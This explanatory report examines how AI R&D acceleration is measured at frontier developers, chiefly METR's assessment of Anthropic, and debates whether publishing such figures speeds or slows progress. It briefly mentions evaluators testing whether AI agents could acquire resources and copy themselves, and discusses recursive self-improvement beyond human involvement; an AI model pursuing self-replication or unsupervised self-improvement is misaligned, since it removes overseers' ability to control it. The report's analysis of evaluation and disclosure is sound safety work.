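# Does measuring AI self-improvement speed up or slow down AI progress?

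## What is being measured and why publishing it is disputed

AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The companies that train the most capable models now use those models for much of the work of building the next ones: writing code, running experiments and, less reliably, deciding which experiments are worth running. The companies and some outside evaluators measure how far this has gone and publish part of what they find. People who worry about the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether publishing helps. Governments and developers might respond to a striking figure by slowing down, or investors might put in more money and rivals might hurry. Publication might also shift people and computing power towards safety without changing the overall pace.

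### Self-improvement, automation, uplift and acceleration

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. It is "full" when no step in the loop needs human work. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the end point as a system that can design and develop its own successor without help. Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable. Forethought, a research organisation, describes a version that runs on software alone, in which AI systems find ways to get more out of existing hardware and the improved systems then find more. Its speed would depend on whether the gains from each round outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

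Everything that can be measured today falls short of the full loop. AI R&D automation is the share of AI research and development work that AI systems do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can take over any of these partly or wholly. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers without AI would have to work to match their output with AI. AI R&D acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI help.

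These numbers can be far apart. In a hypothetical laboratory, researchers work 40 hours a week, spending 30 writing code and 10 choosing experiments and reading the results. An AI system then takes over the coding, and the researchers need an hour and a half to check it. Automation is 75%, because AI does 30 of the original 40 hours of work. A week's work now takes people 11.5 hours, so labour uplift is 40 divided by 11.5, or about 3.5.

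The laboratory does not progress 3.5 times as fast, though, because it has no more computers than before and its experiments have to queue. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, taken from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If labour is multiplied by 3.5 and computing power is unchanged, progress goes up by a factor of 3.5^0.55, or about 2. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, guessed the same pair of numbers in a July note. The formula covers only progress in software, but developers also improve their models by training them on more chips, so the factor of 2 does not describe the acceleration of AI progress as a whole. Recursion begins when the model this laboratory produces takes over some of the remaining 10 hours, and the model after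 that takes over more. It is full only when people work zero hours.

In a May 2026 note, METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. The factor of 3.5 above is uplift on old tasks, the ones the researchers did before they had AI. If they use the time saved to have the AI fix thousands of minor bugs, which would have taken years by hand, uplift on new tasks is enormous. But the gain in value may be small, because nobody had thought those bugs worth fixing. A headline that a company's engineers are "ten times faster" could refer to any of the three.

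### Where the measurements come from

Public benchmarks are the most open form of evidence, since anyone with access to a model can usually run them. Each is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. METR's time horizon, for instance, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Other groups combine many benchmarks into one capability index and use its slope to estimate the pace of progress. These tests focus heavily on software engineering, and Chan and colleagues point out that they leave out much of what makes research hard, such as vague goals and slow, messy feedback. They also measure what a model can do, not how much it speeds up the people who use it, which is the reason Anthropic gives for publishing internal figures.

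Internal figures include the share of a company's code that AI writes, the amount of code each engineer contributes, how often staff have to correct the model, and staff estimates of how much more they get done. Only the developer can collect these figures, and it decides which to release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop in July 2025 and concluded that evidence on AI R&D automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". Companies have a reason to release flattering figures, since strong results help with marketing and recruitment.

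The numbers can also be weak evidence even when no one intends to mislead. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response from an AI safety organisation to one of Anthropic's staff surveys, asked the company to define precisely what it meant by faster work and suggested that a third party run the survey. The following month, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

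Outside evaluators with access to a company are the newest source. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a first round in which its researchers used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with some private information about how the companies used them. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a close study of one developer. It took a small team eleven weeks, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team examined the performance of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

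This kind of access came with the condition that Anthropic could redact any private information, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but, unlike Anthropic, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such thresholds are measured levels at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt, so a disagreement over a measurement can affect what the company has to do.

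### What publication might do

The dispute involves information hazards and race dynamics. An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. Anthropic was describing such a risk when it said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Race dynamics are the pressure on competitors to be less cautious because whoever is slower loses the lead. Anthropic describes this pressure when it writes that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

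Many of the people who do the measuring expect publication to slow AI progress, or at least to make a slowdown possible. They reason that leading developers already believe in self-improvement and are working towards it, while most voters and officials do not know how close it may be, so new evidence changes more minds outside the companies than inside. METR, for example, describes its purpose as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. Two proposals for limiting AI development also depend on measurement. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that every frontier developer stop certain work whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability, and resume once adequate precautions are in place. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that each company set itself a speed limit, with an exception if keeping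 to it would mean falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

Critics of publication, some of whom have built capability tests themselves, expect it to speed up AI progress. Investors can use a smooth upward curve to decide where to put their money, and developers can treat it as a target to beat. If the curve tracks long, independent work on software, that target is close to the skill that self-improvement requires. Critics also see little benefit in publishing, because they doubt that a number will alarm anyone into action. They expect that if anything does, it will be a visible accident.

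Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, want to use measurement to redirect effort. They propose that policymakers identify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks, set thresholds for them, and then use incentives to move talent and computing power out of that work. Some would go to spreading existing AI through the economy, and some to safety research and defences such as patching vulnerable software. Their list of preparations starts with transparency about automated research, since nobody can set a threshold for something they cannot see. The list also includes extending America's lead in AI, which fits poorly with the rest because it is hard to do without advancing the most capable AI.

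People on different sides often mean different things by "speeding up AI". Suppose a leading company is due to reach some dangerous capability in month 24 and its nearest rival in month 30, and safety researchers will start work on protections in month 18. If a published measurement attracts investment and the leader gets there in month 22, the frontier has sped up. If the leader's date doesn't change but the rival gets a useful hint from the measurement and arrives in month 26, the followers have sped up, and the leader has less room for caution because its lead has shrunk from six months to two. The time available for safety work can grow even when the frontier speeds up. If the measurement brings the capability forward to month 22 but also persuades safety researchers to start in month 12, they have ten months instead of the original six.

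Calendar months are a crude unit for measuring a speedup or slowdown in AI progress, because AI may not speed up all work equally. Chan and colleagues warn that AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because success in safety is harder to measure. Governments and other institutions may not speed up at all.

### From a measurement to a change in behaviour

A figure affects the pace of AI only when a person or organisation reads it, comes to believe something new and acts on that belief. Others then react to the action. For example, a legislator who reads about acceleration at one company might propose a limit on automated research, and a developer abroad might see the proposal as an opening and hire faster. To know whether the figure slowed AI down, one would have to trace its effects as far as the foreign developer.

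Each step can fail. Readers may interpret new evidence to fit what they already believe. The experts at CSET's workshop held such different assumptions about how AI research works that the organisers doubted new data would settle their disagreements. Readers may also be convinced but not know what to do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticises automation metrics in general on this point, because it is unclear what value of any of them would indicate excessive risk. And if one careful developer does act, its competitors' reaction may cancel the benefit. Anthropic thinks having more time would probably be good, but fears that a slowdown that only lets the least cautious developers catch up would leave everyone less safe.

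A publication's effect on beliefs should also be judged against what each audience would have known without it, and when. Before METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had already announced a target date for an automated AI researcher. Six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had given its own estimate of acceleration in a system card, the document that a developer publishes alongside a new model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was therefore unsurprised by METR's result, and remarked that people inside the companies had been saying much the same thing for some time.

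Yet by the same account, the assessment led many readers to expect powerful AI sooner, and METR's own team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Some of the assessment's new evidence was data on unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. Fist and Khan note that an independent index kept by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. So a well-informed outsider could reasonably have believed in the summer of 2026 that AI progress was not accelerating, while Anthropic's staff had evidence that it was.

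Outsiders probably learn the most from publication, and the measured company learns almost nothing. Rival developers fall somewhere in between, since they can measure themselves and guess at the rest. Publication can therefore help alert the public, but it also informs investors. If a fact would have come out within six months anyway, publishing it only makes it known up to six months earlier, though that matters more when AI is changing quickly.

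### How the dispute arose

The dispute developed around 2023 over language-model agents, programs that let a language model use tools and carry out a task in many steps. ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, was testing whether such agents could acquire resources and copy themselves. To find the most dangerous things a model could do, the testers had to build a good agent around it, and a full account of their work would have helped others build one. They published a description of their methods that year but withheld the transcripts and the details of the agents. Paul Christiano, who ran the parent organisation, argued for sharing more, even if this led to some extra investment in AI. Developers had similar worries about their own research. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it rarely published work on capabilities, to avoid speeding up their progress.

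METR's time-horizon chart of March 2025 gave the argument a much larger audience. Journalists, investors and safety researchers all discussed it, and critics asked whether an organisation devoted to reducing risk should be publicising this particular skill. Attention then moved from models' capabilities to their use inside AI companies. In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen metrics for AI R&D automation, from staff surveys to the share of research spending that goes on computing. They rated the sensitivity of disclosing each metric and suggested that governments collect some of them confidentially.

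Anthropic then published an essay with previously unreported data up to May 2026. The company had once held back its capabilities research, but in this essay it volunteered evidence of its own acceleration and asked for the world to have the option of a pause. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking their government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. When METR's assessment came out on November 5, AP (2026) reported it under a headline that contrasted Anthropic's acceleration with "slowdown calls". By the end of the month, Tadepalli was arguing that METR had attributed too much of the speed-up to AI and too little to growth in computing power.

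## What the measurements show and how far they can be trusted

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside measurement of AI R&D acceleration so far. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. The companies' own figures mostly suggest faster research too, but many of them measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent time, and estimating progress from activity requires disputed assumptions.

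### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's internal capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

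*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and that it dated Anthropic's unreleased models by the day most of the company's employees could use them. METR did not test these models itself. The dating matters because a model can help build its successor long before it is released to the public, if it is released at all.

The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR estimated that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

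The interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. When METR made other reasonable choices, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, in which case 1.9 is too high, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.4 is probably too low. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", but it said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), the Associated Press story on the assessment, mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

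A ratio like this can mislead when progress comes in steps. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, and then one unusually large model adds an extra 8 points at once. That year's gain is 23 points, about 1.5 times the usual, although the underlying pace has not changed. Anthropic's Mythos models, which are larger than its earlier Opus models, may have been a step of this kind. dprkay (2026) tested this by redrawing METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A jump alone did not fit the data, but a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted well. If that interpretation is right, Anthropic has sped up, but by less than the headline ratio.

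The choice of baseline also affects the result. Epoch AI looked at four measures of AI capability since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it begins before reasoning models appeared and ends well after. The slow early months lower the baseline average, which makes the later pace look faster.

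METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Outsiders cannot check the figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. If AI supplies 80% of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. METR thinks other factors played a part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This does not fully answer Tadepalli's objection, which concerned all the computing power used in research and development, including experiments.

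METR's estimate also applies only to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may be slower. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life". Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

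### What the companies report about themselves

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Neither figure measures progress. The 80% figure leaves out everything in research that isn't code, as well as the time engineers spend directing and checking Claude. Anthropic says the eightfold increase "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

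Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what the factor of eight implies for research as a whole. If coding and the rest of the job matter equally, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research output. If the rest of the job were instead a strict bottleneck, a researcher who used to spend half the week coding could at most double their useful code, even if coding took no time, because they would have only twice as much time for everything else. Since code output rose eightfold, Kwa concluded that the bottleneck was not strict and that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagreed. One reader pointed out that the argument assumes none of the extra code is wasted. Another had seen AI make it easier to test product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

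Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without any AI, counting only projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Success rates bear more directly on whether AI could run research on its own. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another Claude model judged success, and the mix of tasks changed as staff learned what to hand over. To test research judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked various models for a next step. A Claude judge that was shown how each session ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. For the best model of November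 2025, the figure was 51%. The trend is informative, but Anthropic had picked moments when the human was wrong, so the 64% does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposes that developers track how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how they divide their computing power. It estimates that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models and does not measure how much the work mattered. Claude could lead a quarter of the projects and account for most of the improvement in the next model, or for almost none of it.

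In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had not yet sped up research "by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, a private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators and concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller speedup, such as 1.3 times.

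OpenAI published its first detailed figures in September. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gave a ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent running. Until June the ratio had been below one. Fortune's report, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), described this as agents doing "three days work" for each day a human does. That overstates what the ratio shows, because an agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing usable still adds a full workday to the count.

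OpenAI's other data show how much people still do. In the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The success rates also exclude tasks whose outcome OpenAI could not determine, and these may well be the more open-ended ones. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but they also had far more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these indicators.

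OpenAI's researchers were asking fewer questions in an internal support channel, and one team had stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. This modest indicator may be among the more convincing, because nobody was trying to score well on it and it reflects a real delay in research that AI has shortened.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, added the company's own version of the capability index and a comparison of spending on agents with the cost of human labour. This comparison is similar to a metric that Chan and colleagues had proposed in March, the share of research spending that goes on computing. It can show that a company is replacing labour with machines, but not whether the machines do the work well. In the new data, agents' success varied by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026)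 reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference, the running of trained models.

These results look much weaker than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI with an estimate based on benchmark scores. The benchmark estimate for September 1 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which implies an OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes. Some of that gap arises because the benchmark estimate was for the best models available. When Naam compared like with like, the gap shrank to a factor of 33. Naam attributes it to benchmark builders choosing tasks that a machine can grade, which are less common in real research.

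The 12-minute figure is less damning than it sounds, because OpenAI's agents fell short of 80% on quite short tasks but still completed nearly half of those that take two to four hours. Some requests may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses. Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic, which had not published figures in similar detail, so we can learn little from the comparison about Anthropic, the company that METR studied.

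### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published the day after METR's assessment, uses the assessment to estimate labour uplift. It starts from a doubling of progress and, under several assumptions, arrives at an uplift of about ten. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

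Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and "compute multipliers", the improvements in algorithms that make each unit of computing power go further. METR had found that training compute was not growing unusually fast, so algorithms have to supply the whole speed-up. Suppose that training compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of growth per year. To double the total from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which is triple their earlier rate. If training compute used to supply only a third of the growth, algorithmic progress needs to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3, which the post widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

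Better algorithms take labour to invent and computing power to test. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ (labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress takes 4 times the labour (2²), and tripling it takes 9 times (3²). Greenblatt's version of the formula, with an exponent of 0.55 for labour, would give 3.5 and 7.4 times respectively. The two versions are not independent, since Greenblatt helped Cotra with the modelling.

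The last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy improvements first, and when progress is faster they run out of them sooner. Suppose research effort previously had to double every year to keep progress steady. If progress is twice as fast, difficulty also rises twice as fast, and effort has to quadruple every year. Hiring and new chips still supply one doubling, so AI has to supply the other. The uplift needed to sustain the faster pace therefore keeps growing. Cotra estimates that it would reach about 10 after several months at that pace, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

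The result is very sensitive to METR's headline number. The table shows the results of the first two steps for other values within METR's range. These results assume that training compute previously supplied half of the growth, and they leave out the allowance for harder ideas.

| Overall progress compared with before | Algorithmic progress needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
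| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR would not be surprised by either 1.3 or 3, so the calculation is consistent with researchers working anywhere from 2.6 to 25 times as fast. It also attributes the whole speed-up to labour. If Anthropic had twice as much computing power for experiments as the old trend predicts, the labour uplift needed would be half as large, which is why Tadepalli's objection matters so much here.

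Informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about twelvefold, gave Cotra some support for the estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. A tenfold uplift is also a strong claim. It means that each researcher gets through ten days of thinking, reading and typing in every calendar day, which is more than the output of a team of ten, since large teams lose time to coordination.

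### Surveys, saturated tests and delegated tasks

The best-known evidence that self-reports are unreliable is a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards they believed that it had made them 20% faster.

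METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but abandoned the design in February 2026. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, according to a METR statement reprinted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. METR (2026) found that the data tended to lack the tasks on which participants expected AI to help most, so it thinks the speed-up it measured is probably a lower bound.

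These trials do not give a simple correction for the surveys. The first showed that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong, but it tested much weaker tools than Anthropic's staff had in 2026. The second probably understated the benefit. In a later METR survey, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. METR (2026) expected that difference and gives reasons to doubt even the lower figures. The same respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. If people exaggerate by about the same proportion each year, the growth is real even though the levels are too high. But respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, so that assumption is far from certain.

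Benchmarks avoid the problem of self-reporting but run out of difficult tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI described this problem with METR's time horizon. METR locates a model's limit by finding tasks it can do and harder ones it cannot, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. With so few failures left, METR could not tell how far the model's limit lay beyond those tasks, and the apparent acceleration might have been a statistical artefact. Later, for Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours. This saturation can also hide progress, because a model that already scores 98% on a test has almost no room to improve its score. METR lists saturation among the limits of its November assessment, since Anthropic's benchmarks are saturating too.

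Developers have begun to publish pretraining loss, a measure without this ceiling. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, after OpenAI released its own. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. The curve could therefore miss much of the recent progress in automated research.

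Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, has a more basic objection, which is that the tasks researchers delegate to AI do not add up to faster progress. If a laboratory hands over nine tenths of its tasks, its pace may depend on the remaining tenth. OpenAI partly agrees, warning that the work AI cannot do will take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Anthropic answers that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude now does this kind of work well.

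Narayanan's point is hard to answer when the evidence is a share of code or a number of agent-workdays. It has less force against METR's assessment, because the capability index measures the resulting models, regardless of who did the work. A sceptic of that evidence has to argue that benchmark gains overstate real ones, as Naam does, or that something other than AI caused them. Both are possible, but the evidence as a whole makes it hard to conclude that AI has made no difference to Anthropic's pace. The size of the difference remains open, and a factor of 1.3 fits the published evidence nearly as well as a factor of 2.

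### Whose beliefs moved

Some well-informed people outside Anthropic changed their minds in November. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research had written that AI was very unlikely to be making Anthropic's staff work the equivalent of four times as fast. Cotra's estimate was now more than twice that, and Cotra called METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

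Mowshowitz asked why anyone had expected the companies' secret evidence to differ from what their staff had been saying in public. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and anyone who had accepted that figure had to revise their view much less in November. But outsiders had some reason to discount a company's own figure. METR added a judgement from people outside the company who had seen the private data.

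Expectations had also been rising before November for reasons unrelated to internal data. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, largely because of what publicly available models could do on big software projects. The November shift partly continued this earlier one, so METR's assessment cannot explain all of it.

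Others drew the opposite conclusion from that month's data. Two weeks after Cotra wrote that a simple extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year, Naam argued that real-world evidence had refuted such forecasts. Cotra relied on the growth of an index at Anthropic, and Naam on success rates at OpenAI and Google. They could accept each other's numbers and still disagree about which ones indicate what happens next. The organisers of CSET's workshop had expected this kind of stalemate in the debate over an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement.

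### What a wrong number would do

Suppose a safety team expects a dangerous capability to arrive in 24 months at the old pace of progress and is considering a 15-month project. If progress is really 1.3 times as fast, the capability will arrive in about 18 months, and the project is worth starting. But if the published figure is 2, the team will expect the capability in 12 months and drop the project for something quicker and probably less useful. If instead the published figure is 1.3 and the real one is 2, the team will start the project, and the capability will arrive three months before the project is finished.

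An overestimate of acceleration could also push governments into emergency measures, and make officials less willing to listen next time if nothing dramatic followed. It could persuade investors that the leading company was increasing its lead, and persuade its rivals that they had to hurry. An underestimate would reduce some of that pressure, but it could leave a developer without the safeguards its own policy requires at a higher level of acceleration, and leave a government thinking it had years to write rules when it had months.

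## What a published measurement teaches other developers

Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment because the details could help other developers. Whether that concern is reasonable depends on what a competitor could do with each detail. A description of how one company used AI to speed up its research is much more useful to a competitor than a statement that AI is speeding up research.

### Kinds of information hazard

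*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), classifies the risks of spreading true information, partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In AI research, the equivalent might be a table of every change a company made to its training method and how much computing power each one saved.

An idea hazard doesn't require such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Proof that something is possible also makes others more likely to succeed at it. If a company reported that its models could plan and run a month of training experiments unsupervised, competitors would know that this was achievable, even if the report left out the method.

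Attention hazards can arise from facts that are already public, because an adversary can't explore every option and benefits when someone points out the promising ones. METR's time-horizon chart mostly covered models that anyone could use, but it drew a lot of attention to long software tasks.

A template hazard is the risk that others will copy a harmful example or a way of working. OpenAI's account of how its researchers delegate to agents could be a template for a company that has capable models but has not yet reorganised its teams around them.

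Finally, a signalling hazard arises from what an action reveals about the person or organisation behind it. A company that publishes a steep curve may appear confident of its lead, and competitors may react more to that apparent confidence than to the curve. Bostrom warns that concealment can also be revealing, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

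These categories describe how information travels, not who is harmed. Bostrom uses a separate term, competitiveness hazard, for the risk that a rival gains strength at one's own expense. That harms the company, but it harms the public only if dangerous capabilities arrive sooner or developers become less careful. The two concerns are easy to confuse. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, described the material missing from METR's report as both commercially sensitive and able to accelerate other developers.

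### Four levels of detail

The least a company can disclose is that AI is speeding up its research at all. This would be useful to a competitor that doubted such a speedup was possible, but few leading developers still doubt it. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues cited forecasts of an automated AI researcher from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The size of the speed-up is more useful, because a competitor can compare it with its own. Suppose a developer would have to take a fifth of its research computers away from experiments to run coding agents. By Greenblatt's formula, losing those computers would slow its software progress by about 10%. If the developer expects the agents to speed up its software work by 10%, it has no reason to switch. If it concludes from a published figure that the true gain is 60%, it would expect to progress about 45% faster by switching. That gives it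 a reason to try, although it still doesn't know how to get that gain and its models may be too weak to deliver it.

A breakdown of which parts of research have sped up, such as OpenAI's November figures, is more detailed still. A competitor whose engineers still checked training runs by hand could see that agents handled most such checks at OpenAI but usually failed at complex inference code. It could then start by giving agents the work they were most likely to do well. The way a company divides its computing power is similarly revealing, since heavy internal use of its own models suggests that it finds them worth the cost. Chan and colleagues want governments to collect this figure, among others, confidentially and perhaps publish only a total for the industry.

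A measurement can be sensitive for reasons other than the risk of helping a rival. Chan and colleagues rate comparisons between AI systems and human teams as low to moderate in sensitivity, partly because a win for the AI systems could make the public worry about unemployment or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion. For anyone who hopes that publication will prompt caution, that public worry is a reason to release the result.

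The most detailed disclosure is the method itself, and most of the danger comes from disclosing it. Many research ideas fail, and finding out which ones work takes researchers' time and computing power. If a company had to test fifty ideas to find a good one, a competitor that learns which one worked can skip the other forty-nine. Anthropic's redactions seem to follow this ranking. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but some of the redacted evidence was so sensitive that METR found it hard to describe what was missing.

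This ranking assumes that competitors already believe in the goal. If they do not, the most valuable thing they learn can be simply that someone else is pursuing it.

### Graphite and the atomic bomb

The best-known case of scientists withholding a measurement from a rival comes from the Second World War. By 1939 physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium atom and that the split released more neutrons. To sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium, they needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Heavy water would work but was scarce. Graphite was plentiful, but nobody knew whether it absorbed too many neutrons.

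In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, tried to persuade colleagues in America and France to stop publishing on chain reactions. The attempt failed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University found that sufficiently pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be usable in a chain reaction. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret. By Szilard's account, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd, but gave way when their senior colleague George Pegram sided with Szilard.

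In Germany, Walther Bothe made a similar measurement and in early 1941 reported a value that seemed to rule graphite out. The usual explanation is that the graphite contained impurities such as boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The German programme relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked. The programme never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Fermi's team achieved one with graphite in Chicago in December 1942.

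If Fermi had published, German physicists would probably have seen that Bothe's value was wrong. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, pointed to the impurities anyway, and army officials seem to have decided that making pure enough graphite would cost too much. Germany also spent far less on its project than the United States did. Secrecy may have denied the Germans a chance to change course, but it probably didn't decide the outcome.

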